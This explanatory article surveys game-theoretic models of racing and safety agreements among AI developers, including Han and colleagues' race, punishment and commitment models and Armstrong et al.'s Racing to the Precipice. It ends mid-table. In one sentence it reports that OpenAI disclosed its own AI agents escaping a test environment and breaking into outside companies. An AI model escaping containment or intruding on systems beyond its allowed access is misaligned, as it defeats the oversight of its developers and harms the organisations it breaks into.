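# Safety agreements among rival AI developers: how they are designed, verified and enforced

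## What a safety agreement between rival developers is and why they might want one

A safety agreement between rival AI developers is a set of promises they make to one another about the precautions they will take, with each relying on the others to keep theirs. A developer here means any company or state programme that builds advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The precautions might include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, or holding back stronger models until research on controlling them has caught up. These precautions take time and money, so developers competing to be first have a reason to skimp on them. An agreement is one way to remove that reason.

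A pledge, unlike an agreement, is a promise that one developer makes alone and that binds no rival. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) includes a pledge by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that the company will give outside evaluators the sort of access an employee has, whatever its competitors do. The paper also calls for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress across companies in democratic countries, and later for coordination with authoritarian governments. These measures would require agreements because no company can deliver them by itself.

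A government imposes regulation on all developers within reach of its laws, whether or not they consent, while a safety agreement binds only those who join. A developer can be subject to both. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading laboratories to jointly negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. These legislators had sponsored AI laws in New York, Illinois and California, and they did not offer the framework as a replacement for government action. They asked for it because they expected the technology to advance faster than legislatures could act. Three months earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

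An agreement has five working parts:

- The terms set out what each developer must do or leave undone.
- The parties are the developers who have joined.
- Checks, or verification, are the means by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping the agreement.
- Penalties are what a party loses by breaking the terms.
- Rules for revision and exit settle how the parties change the terms as the technology moves, and how one of them may leave.

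### The incentive problem

Suppose two developers each choose between following the safety precautions and skipping them (SAFE and UNSAFE in formal models of the race). The made-up numbers below show how good each outcome is for each developer.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

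If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. So A does better by rushing whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both rush and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which is defined by the order of its payoffs. Rushing while the other is careful (4) beats both being careful (3), which beats both rushing (1), which beats being careful alone (0). *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) writes this order as T > R > P > S.

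The game changes if the 4 becomes a 2, perhaps because customers shun a carelessly built model or because a rushed model is likely enough to ruin its maker. A now prefers to be careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still prefers to rush if B rushes (1 against 0). It is stable for both to be careful or for both to rush, and which outcome occurs depends on what each developer expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or Stag Hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their places.

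Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. In the assurance game, care is worth 3*p* to A and rushing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better by being careful if *p* is above 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, care is still worth 3*p*, but rushing is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1. Rushing is therefore always worth one point more, however confident A is that B will be careful.

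Developers in a prisoner's dilemma therefore need penalties to keep an agreement. If every developer who rushes is certain to lose more than 1 point, being careful becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. A narrower penalty of 2 points, applied only when a developer rushes while its rival is careful, reduces that developer's payoff from 4 to 2 and creates an assurance game. Each party then wants to keep the agreement as long as the others do, and the main obstacle is a lack of confidence that they will. Verification matters in both cases because a breach must be detected before it can be punished.

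### Which game are developers playing?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would probably advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their answers fit both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games each developer prefers mutual restraint to a race. The harder question is what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. It would hold back too in an assurance game, but race ahead in a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the more pessimistic of the two labels.

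*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), starts from the same Davos exchange. It models two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's, while every advance of the technological frontier raises the chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. When the risk is low, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in the assurance game.

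*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again, and finds three zones of danger. When the danger is low, firms race and earn more than they would by keeping to a safe pace together, so they have no profit motive for an agreement. In the middle zone, racing and a shared safe pace are both stable. When the danger is high, only the safe pace is stable. A firm in the middle zone cannot bring about the shared safe pace, which is the better outcome, by slowing down alone. In one worked case, a leader slows until its rival draws level, while the rival races throughout. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would earn by racing from the start, and this difference is enough to keep the race going.

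*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players may race however large the shared catastrophe is if coming first brings a large advantage. The original numbers in the table show how a large catastrophe can fail to deter them. If at least one developer rushes, both bear the same expected loss from a disaster, *D*, which is subtracted from every outcome except mutual care. When its rival is certain to rush, A gets −*D* by being careful and 1 − *D* by rushing, so rushing is better by one point no matter how large *D* is. When the rival may be careful, care is better once the probability of that, *p*, exceeds 1/*D*, which is 50% if *D* is 2 and 10% if *D* is 10. A larger catastrophe therefore never rules out both developers rushing, but it reduces the confidence an agreement has to supply. A developer who puts *D* below 1, because it thinks the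 danger is exaggerated, is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

A single game probably won't describe every case. Cobben and colleagues associate races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. They also had a language model match 604 strategic AI risks to six classic games, and the average risk fitted three of them. The matching was deliberately generous, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that more than one game can describe the same situation.

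### Free riding, and why a race is not like climate change

A developer that stays outside an agreement, or cheats inside it, can free-ride by enjoying whatever safety the others' restraint produces without slowing its own development. A milder form of free-riding arises when firms learn of each other's decisions with a delay. Each would then like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting. Fudenberg and Koh find in *Racing to Ruin* that, at middling levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. The equilibrium returns only when detection becomes faster still.

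Climate change is the familiar example of free riding, but it only partly resembles a technology race. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, describe the climate problem as unwillingness to bear a personal cost for a target the whole group wants. In a technology race, the winner also gains an advantage over everyone else. A country that keeps burning coal saves money, but its neighbours' cuts still slow the warming. A developer who rushes takes the prize from the careful one, so being careful alone is worth 0 in the table, less than joining the rush. Lone restraint may also add very little safety, because the danger comes from whichever developer is in front.

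It also matters who suffers the disaster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it harms all firms, while in the models of Han and colleagues it harms the developer who took the risk. If only a developer who rushed bore the loss *D* in the table, any *D* above 1 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did, even without an agreement. The case for an agreement is strongest where a careless developer puts others at risk as well as itself.

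### How the idea developed

The earliest of these models, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It imagines several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. The danger rises with enmity between the teams and, in most situations, with the number of teams. Knowing more about capabilities can also raise the danger, because a leader who sees a close rival gives up safety to stay ahead. The paper mentions agreements only in passing, as something friendlier teams might use to avoid a race to the bottom.

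That finding about information concerns knowledge of how capable the teams are. No team in the model makes a promise that another could check, so the finding doesn't quite count against verification. It is still a reason to prefer inspections that show whether a developer is keeping the terms without revealing how far ahead it is.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then working at OpenAI, made the fuller case for cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Customers, liability law and regulation normally push companies to make safe products, but all three are weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, many of the harms fall on third parties, and the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what a company could pay. Competition makes this worse, because a company that cuts its safety work gains ground on its rivals, who then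 cut theirs. In the extreme, this continues until winning is barely worth the effort. If the companies would all prefer a safer outcome, they have a collective action problem and a selfish reason to solve it.

Askell and colleagues think drug companies don't race to the bottom in the same way, probably because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. AI companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete over research and products. Limiting cooperation to safety is important because collective action problems between companies sometimes benefit everyone else, as when a price war benefits customers.

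Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is high trust, meaning a high *p*. The other four concern the payoffs. In the assurance game, each of the following changes alone lowers the confidence a developer needs from 1/2 to 1/3.

| Factor | Payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both careful | 3 to 4 |
| Low exposure | Careful alone | 0 to 0.5 |
| Low advantage | Rushing alone | 2 to 1 |
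| Shared downside | Both rushing | 1 to 0.5 |

Repeated dealings can also encourage cooperation. A developer that expects rivals to retaliate later gains less by cheating now, so a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a Stag Hunt. But Askell and colleagues concede that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. They also assume that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, which it doesn't in some industries. And they treat cooperation as all or nothing, although real companies can be partly careful or break an unclear promise unintentionally.

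The Anh Han of Teesside University and colleagues then built a family of formal models. In the baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), SAFE development costs more and is slower than UNSAFE development. The outcome depends heavily on the disaster risk, *p*<sub>r</sub>, which is the probability that a developer who always skips precautions loses everything in an accident. Developers choose safety anyway when this risk is very high, and rushing is better even for the group when it is very low. In between is a dilemma zone, where all developers would do better being safe but competition pushes them to be unsafe. Han and colleagues also let developers copy a rival's last move, a standard way of sustaining cooperation in repeated games, but this did not make safe conduct more common. They also doubted that agreements would enforce themselves, given the record of treaties on climate, timber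 and fisheries.

The question became practical in 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned of the pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Six US companies signed a set of voluntary commitments at the end of that month, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). By December they had promised to hire outside auditors before the year ended, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers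 much about the dangers of stronger ones, but by 2026 researchers could use the extra time to study those dangers.

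## A model of the race: when safe conduct needs outside help

The payoffs in the earlier tables were made up. *To regulate or not* derives them from features of the race, such as how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions and how likely it is to ruin itself. This makes it possible to work out when competing developers would be careful on their own and when they would need an agreement or a regulator.

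The model has six ingredients:

- *W* is the average number of rounds of development that a careful developer needs to finish the race.
- *c* is the cost of following the precautions (SAFE) for one round. Skipping them (UNSAFE) costs nothing.
- *s* is the speed of an UNSAFE developer, where a SAFE one has speed 1. If *s* is 1.5, the UNSAFE developer finishes in two thirds of the time.
- *b* is the revenue available in each round from products made along the way. Developers share it in proportion to their speeds.
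- *B* is the prize for finishing first, which developers split if they tie.
- *p*<sub>r</sub> is the disaster risk for a developer who always skips precautions. One who skips them half the time runs half the risk.

In the simplified version that Han and colleagues use in later work, a developer facing one rival earns the following in each round.

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
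| **SAFE** | *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **UNSAFE** | *sb*/(*s* + 1) | *b*/2 |

Their usual values are *c* = 1, *b* = 4 and *s* = 1.5. A SAFE developer then earns 1 against a SAFE rival and 0.6 against an UNSAFE one, while an UNSAFE developer earns 2.4 and 2 against the same rivals.

A developer who plays SAFE throughout the race and one who plays UNSAFE throughout receive the following average payoffs per round, which account for the prize and the risk of disaster.

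| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) × [*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)] | (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) × [*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2] |

Two safe developers tie and split the prize. An unsafe developer beats a safe one and takes all of it. Because it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, the prize is worth *sB*/*W* per round rather than *B*/*W*. The factor 1 − *p*<sub>r</sub> is the unsafe developer's chance of avoiding disaster.

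### Three zones of risk

Suppose the prize is large and fairly close. In the paper's main example, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while the revenue along the way is only 4 per round. Dropping the small terms and counting in units of *B*/*W* gives a much simpler table.

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s* | (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s*/2 |

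The developers as a group do better by all being safe when 1/2 is greater than (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s*/2, that is, when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/*s*.

Whether developers will be safe depends on how they choose, and in this model they imitate success rather than calculate their best move. A population of developers, 100 in most of the simulations, races in pairs. From time to time, developer A compares its average payoff with developer B's and adopts B's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βd</sup>), where *d* is B's payoff minus A's and β sets how strongly that difference affects the choice. With β at 0.1, A copies B 73% of the time if B earns 10 points more, and half the time if they earn the same. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random.

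The population is therefore nearly always all safe or all unsafe, and it switches when a lone newcomer's strategy happens to spread to everyone. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is more likely to take over a population using the other strategy than the reverse. In a large population, the risk-dominant strategy is the one that earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe opponents. This is roughly because a takeover passes through every mix, from one newcomer to one holdout, so both kinds of opponent count equally.

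Being safe is risk-dominant when 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s* + (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s*/2. This simplifies to *p*<sub>r</sub> above 1 − 1/(3*s*), a higher bar than the 1 − 1/*s* at which safety becomes better for the group. With *s* at 1.5, the two thresholds divide the range of risk into three zones:

- Below 0.33 is the innovation zone, where developers rush and earn more by doing so than they would by all being safe.
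- Between 0.33 and 0.78 is the dilemma zone, where they would earn more if all were safe, but imitation leads them to rush.
- Above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where they become safe without outside help.

At a disaster risk of 0.6, for example, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each. An unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 0.6, and the rival gets nothing. *To regulate or not* concludes that regulators should push for safety only in the dilemma zone. Pushing for it would cost developers money in the innovation zone and have no effect in the compliance zone.

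### Two different games in the dilemma zone

The paper treats the dilemma zone as one region, but it contains two different games. If its rival is safe, a developer's payoff is 1/2 for being safe and (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s* for rushing. Rushing has the higher payoff when *p*<sub>r</sub> is below 1 − 1/(2*s*), which is 0.67 when *s* is 1.5. The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when *p*<sub>r</sub> is between 0.33 and 0.67, and in an assurance game from 0.67 upwards.

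In the assurance game, the confidence a developer needs in its rival falls quickly as the risk of disaster grows. Let *q* be the probability that the rival is safe. Being safe is worth *q*/2, while rushing is worth (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s* × (1 + *q*)/2. At a disaster risk of 0.7, a developer must be 82% confident that its rival is safe before being safe is the better choice. The threshold falls to 50% at a risk of 0.78, which is the same condition as risk dominance, and to 18% at a risk of 0.9.

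This means that developers may still rush in the compliance zone. Even at a risk of 0.9, a developer who is sure that its rival will rush gets 0.075 by rushing too and almost nothing by being safe. Imitators eventually stop rushing because one of them tries being safe at random and others copy it. A few companies that watch each other closely might keep rushing. An agreement could help them, and be easy to keep, because it only has to make each company a little more confident that its rivals will be safe.

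The problem is harder with more developers, because a safe developer shares in the prize only if all its rivals are safe, and a lone unsafe developer takes the prize from all the others instead of just one. The appendix to *To regulate or not* shows that, with *N* developers, safety is risk-dominant only if *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/(*NHs*), where *H* is 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*. Safety is still better for the group when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/*s*. By the same reasoning as before, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when *p*<sub>r</sub> rises above 1 − 1/(*Ns*). The table gives the thresholds when *s* is 1.5.

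| Developers | Safety is better for the group above | Assurance game above | Safety is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

With four developers, then, the prisoner's dilemma covers half of the whole range of risk.

### Why retaliation fails in a short race

The copying strategy in *To regulate or not* plays SAFE in the first round and then does what the rival did in the previous round. When the prize is large, adding this strategy to the population changes neither threshold.

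This is because the copier loses the race in the first round, when it advances one step and its unsafe rival advances 1.5. From then on both move at the same speed, so the rival keeps its half-step lead to the end and takes the whole prize. Retaliation only reduces the small revenue the rival earns along the way. At a disaster risk of 0.6, and with the values used above, an unsafe developer averages 60.96 per round against a rival that is always safe and 60.80 against one that retaliates.

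The risk of being caught has little effect for the same reason. In the full model, a developer that plays UNSAFE has some probability of being discovered, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Even if it also earns nothing in every later round, the thresholds for a large prize don't change, because it still collects the prize. To deter rushing in a short race, a penalty has to reduce either the developer's speed or the prize.

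Retaliation works much better in a long race. Over a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round, and nearly all income comes from the revenue along the way. Developers then earn 1 per round if all are safe and 2(1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>) if all are unsafe, so safety is better for the group when the risk is above 0.5. But according to the paper, copiers already prevail over unsafe developers at a risk of 0.25. Between these values, developers would be more careful than is good for their own earnings, so the paper recommends encouraging risk-taking.

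That recommendation is less well supported than the results for short races. A copier that meets an unsafe rival plays UNSAFE in every round but the first, yet its payoff in the paper's matrix includes no disaster risk. If it ran the same risk as its rival, the disaster risk above which copiers prevail would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and they would prevail exactly when safety was better for the group. Developers can still be too careful if unsafe conduct is often caught, because a safe developer collects the whole revenue of any round in which its rival is caught. With a 50% chance of being caught, always being safe is risk-dominant at any level of disaster risk, although the group would earn more by rushing when that risk is below 0.33.

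### What people do in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a short version of this race online. The payoffs per round were the 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2 given above. A prize of 100 went to whoever was ahead when the race stopped, after nine rounds on average. The maximum disaster risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, and only the player who took the risk bore it.

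In theory, people should play much more safely at 90% than at 60%, because the best strategy at 60% starts unsafe, while the best at 90% starts safe and then copies. But there was no significant difference between the two across the 338 participants analysed. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict unsafe play either. The evolutionary model fitted the results best when its players imitated success only very weakly and often behaved at random. The thresholds are therefore better as a guide to incentives than as predictions of where behaviour will change.

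The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people did. When two players were level and a participant had just played SAFE, the odds of switching to UNSAFE were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played UNSAFE. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned comparisons had failed, and they caution against treating them as causal. The results still fit the worry that one developer's carelessness spreads to others. People retaliated much as the copying strategy does, and there was still plenty of unsafe play.

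### Racing to the Precipice

In Han's model, all developers are equally able, and each either follows the precautions or skips them. In the older model of Armstrong and colleagues, ability varies and safety is a matter of degree. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. If the winner's safety level is 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

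A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to every other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, so at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is worth no more to a team than a disaster. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of knowledge. In the simplest, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and the cut makes that win riskier by ε. The gain and the loss are equal at a safety level of μ/(*en*). If this value is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

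If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risks, because they need the extra speed. If everyone knows everyone's capability, safety depends on the gap between the top two teams. The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by the enmity, *e*, which is just low enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

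The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five makes every case in the table more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and μ is high. Only weak teams take risks then, so a disaster requires every team to be weak, which becomes less likely as teams join. With μ at 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

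In this model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But it is sometimes lower when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. When two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and μ is also 0.5, the risk is 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if both know both. So whether developers should tell each other how far they have got depends on how hostile they are and how much they can gain by cutting corners.

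### Networks and uncertainty

In Han's baseline model, any developer may race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks, where developers compete only with their neighbours. On a grid where each developer had four or eight neighbours, the results were almost the same as in the baseline. On scale-free networks, where most developers have a few links and a handful have very many, unsafe conduct fell markedly in both short and long races. It fell further when a developer's neighbours also tended to be linked to one another.

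Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use this inequality by concentrating on the small, well-connected minority whose conduct influences everyone else. That may well apply to the wider AI industry, where many small firms watch a few large ones. It seems less applicable to the leading developers, because they are few and all compete with one another. Their situation is closer to the fully connected case, where the dilemma zone is widest. The networks also vary only in how many rivals each developer has, and all developers still have the same speed and face the same risk.

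Other models examine uncertainty in races between states. Fernández Domingos and Han cite *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), as one of several studies that analyse how uncertainty and competition can encourage states to deploy risky technology or neglect safety. Uncertainty may sometimes discourage racing instead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models states choosing whether to accept a moratorium when they are unsure whether superintelligence is possible at all. A front-runner that might otherwise race with confidence therefore cannot be sure of winning.

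### Who suffers the disaster?

The most doubtful assumption in the race model is that a disaster wipes out only the earnings of the developer who took the risk. *To regulate or not* relaxes this in its appendix by letting the careful rival lose some or all of its earnings too. When the prize is large, the thresholds stay the same, because a careful developer who has lost the race has almost no earnings left to lose. The paper concludes that its results are robust to shared disasters, but a serious AI disaster could destroy far more than the income from the race, including a company's other business and the lives of the people who run it.

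The paper doesn't cover losses of this kind, but they are easy to add. Suppose that, if anyone rushes, there is a probability *p*<sub>r</sub> of a disaster that costs both developers an extra amount *L*, measured in the same units of *B*/*W*. Repeating the three comparisons gives thresholds of (*ks* − 1)/(*ks* + 2*L*), where *k* is 1 for safety being better for the group, 2 for the start of the assurance game and 3 for risk dominance. With *s* at 1.5, they are:

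| Extra loss to each developer (*L*) | Safety is better for the group above | Assurance game above | Safety is risk-dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The dilemma zone moves down to much lower risks. If only the risk-taker suffers, a 10% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone, where, under the model, developers are best left alone. If the disaster harms everyone by five times the value of the prize, the same 10% puts them in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement with penalties would make them all better off. With the same shared harm, a 60% risk is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and safety becomes risk-dominant. Rushing is still the best reply to a rival who is certain to rush, however large *L* is.

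All these thresholds are based only on the developers' payoffs. "Social welfare" in the paper means their average payoff, which excludes harm to the public. Including that harm would lower the risk at which safety becomes better for society, but it wouldn't change the developers' incentives. Outside help would therefore be useful over a wider range of risk than the dilemma zone.

The innovation zone depends on another debatable choice, averaging payoffs per round. This makes a prize that arrives in two thirds of the time worth 1.5 times as much, which is reasonable if the winner can immediately start another race or if society badly needs the technology soon. If developers cared only about the total they won, *s* would drop out of the simplified table. They would then do better if all were safe than if all rushed, at any disaster risk above zero. The assurance game would begin at a risk of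 0.5, and safety would be risk-dominant above 0.67.

Nobody can measure *p*<sub>r</sub> or *s* for advanced AI with any precision, so nobody can be sure which zone the developers are in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, see this as a serious obstacle to punishing unsafe conduct only where it does harm, because a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed in advance, when there is the least evidence about either. They therefore turn to voluntary commitments.

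## Models of punishment, reward and signed commitments

Han and colleagues turned to voluntary commitments because of a problem they had found in an earlier model, where developers punish careless rivals without agreeing on anything first. That model, in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, adds a strategy called PS to the race. A PS developer always plays SAFE. If its rival has just played UNSAFE, it reduces the rival's speed by *s*<sub>β</sub> and loses *s*<sub>α</sub> of its own. In practice, a developer might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share research with it.

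### Punishment without an agreement

If punishment slows both developers by the same amount, and that amount is at least *s*, the speed of an unsafe developer, both stop and neither wins the prize. In units of *B*/*W*, as before, a PS developer then gets 1/2 against another PS developer and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets nothing against a PS developer and (1 − *p*<sub>r</sub>)*s*/2 against another unsafe one. PS is therefore risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more against an even mix of the two, when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − 1/*s*. This threshold is the lower edge of the dilemma zone, so punishers prevail over unsafe developers throughout the zone, even though each punishment slows them as much as it slows the rival. In most models of cooperation, punishment helps only if it harms the punisher much less than the target.

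Weaker punishment covers less of the zone. An unsafe developer that loses less than *s* still wins the race, but takes longer, so its prize is worth about *s* − *s*<sub>α</sub> per round instead of *s*. Punishers then prevail when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above roughly 1 − 1/(3*s* − 2*s*<sub>α</sub>). With *s* at 1.5, this gives:

| Speed that each developer loses | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
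| **Punishers prevail above a disaster risk of** | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The results in the middle columns depend on averaging payoffs per round. An unsafe developer that wins late still gets the whole prize, so if developers cared only about their total earnings, equal punishment would have no effect unless it stopped the race altogether.

When all developers are safe, those willing to punish earn the same as those that never punish, so non-punishers can spread by chance. Unsafe developers can then take over, because they beat non-punishers throughout the dilemma zone. They last until punishers return, and the cycle repeats.

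### Over-regulation, and rewards as an alternative

Punishment is much more powerful when it slows the punisher only a little. Suppose a punisher gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from its rival. After the first round, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the rival at 0.5, so the punisher overtakes and wins the whole prize after about 142 rounds, which is worth 0.70 to it. With these speed losses, punishers prevail at any disaster risk, including zero.

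In the innovation zone, punishment that makes developers safe also makes them worse off. At a disaster risk of 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 0.675 each and two safe ones earn 0.5 each, so a population that punishers have made safe earns 26% less than an unsafe one. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. It occurs only if the punisher ends up faster than the developer it punishes, so it can't occur when punishment slows both equally.

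The argument against over-regulation is weaker than it may look. When *s* is 1.5, too much safety lowers developers' earnings by at most a third compared with rushing, and this loss falls to zero as the risk approaches 0.33. The argument also leaves out shared disasters and harm to the public, both of which narrow the range of risks at which rushing is better.

Han and colleagues also model rewards. An RS developer always plays SAFE and speeds up a safe rival by *s*<sub>β</sub> while slowing itself by *s*<sub>α</sub>, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. Two RS developers speed each other up, so both move at 1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub>. They prevail over unsafe developers when *p*<sub>r</sub> is above 1 − (1 + *s*<sub>β</sub> − *s*<sub>α</sub>)/(3*s*). A reward therefore helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If *s*<sub>α</sub> is 1.5 and *s*<sub>β</sub>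 is 3, the threshold falls from 0.78 to 0.44.

A safe developer can accept help from an RS developer without giving any, then overtake it and win the prize, so RS is always rare. Even so, RS developers can displace unsafe ones before ordinary safe developers replace the RS developers. In the innovation zone, unsafe developers then return, so rewards do not cause over-regulation. In the dilemma zone, punishment reduces unsafe conduct at least as much as rewards do, unless the rewards are both expensive and very efficient. When developers can use either, punishers displace rewarders by accepting their help without returning it.

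Han and colleagues recommend rewards when nobody knows how risky the technology is, and strong sanctions when there is early evidence that the risk is high. The commitment model is meant to provide the benefits of punishment even when the risk is unknown.

### An agreement that developers may refuse

In the commitment model of Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, punishment applies only to developers who have promised to be safe. Before a race, each of the two developers says whether it will commit to playing SAFE in every round. The agreement takes effect only if both commit. If a developer commits and then plays UNSAFE, its rival (peer punishment) or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. Committing may also reduce a developer's payoff by ε in each round.

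There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Commits? | If there is an agreement | If there is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AS-in** | Yes | Plays SAFE, never punishes | Plays UNSAFE |
| **PS** | Yes | Plays SAFE, punishes a cheat | Plays UNSAFE |
| **AU-in** | Yes | Cheats by playing UNSAFE | Plays UNSAFE |
| **AS-out** | No | Does not apply | Plays SAFE |
| **AU-out** | No | Does not apply | Plays UNSAFE |

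PS has changed since the earlier model. It used to be safe against everyone, but now it rushes whenever its rival refuses to sign.

The table below gives the payoff to the developer in each row when the disaster risk is 0.5 and punishment slows both the punisher and the cheat by 1. These payoffs follow from the model's rules when the prize is large, and leave out small terms such as ε.

| | PS | AS-in | AU-in | AS-out | AU-out |
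|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PS** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| **AS-in** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| **AU-in** | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| **AS-out** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| **AU-out** | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

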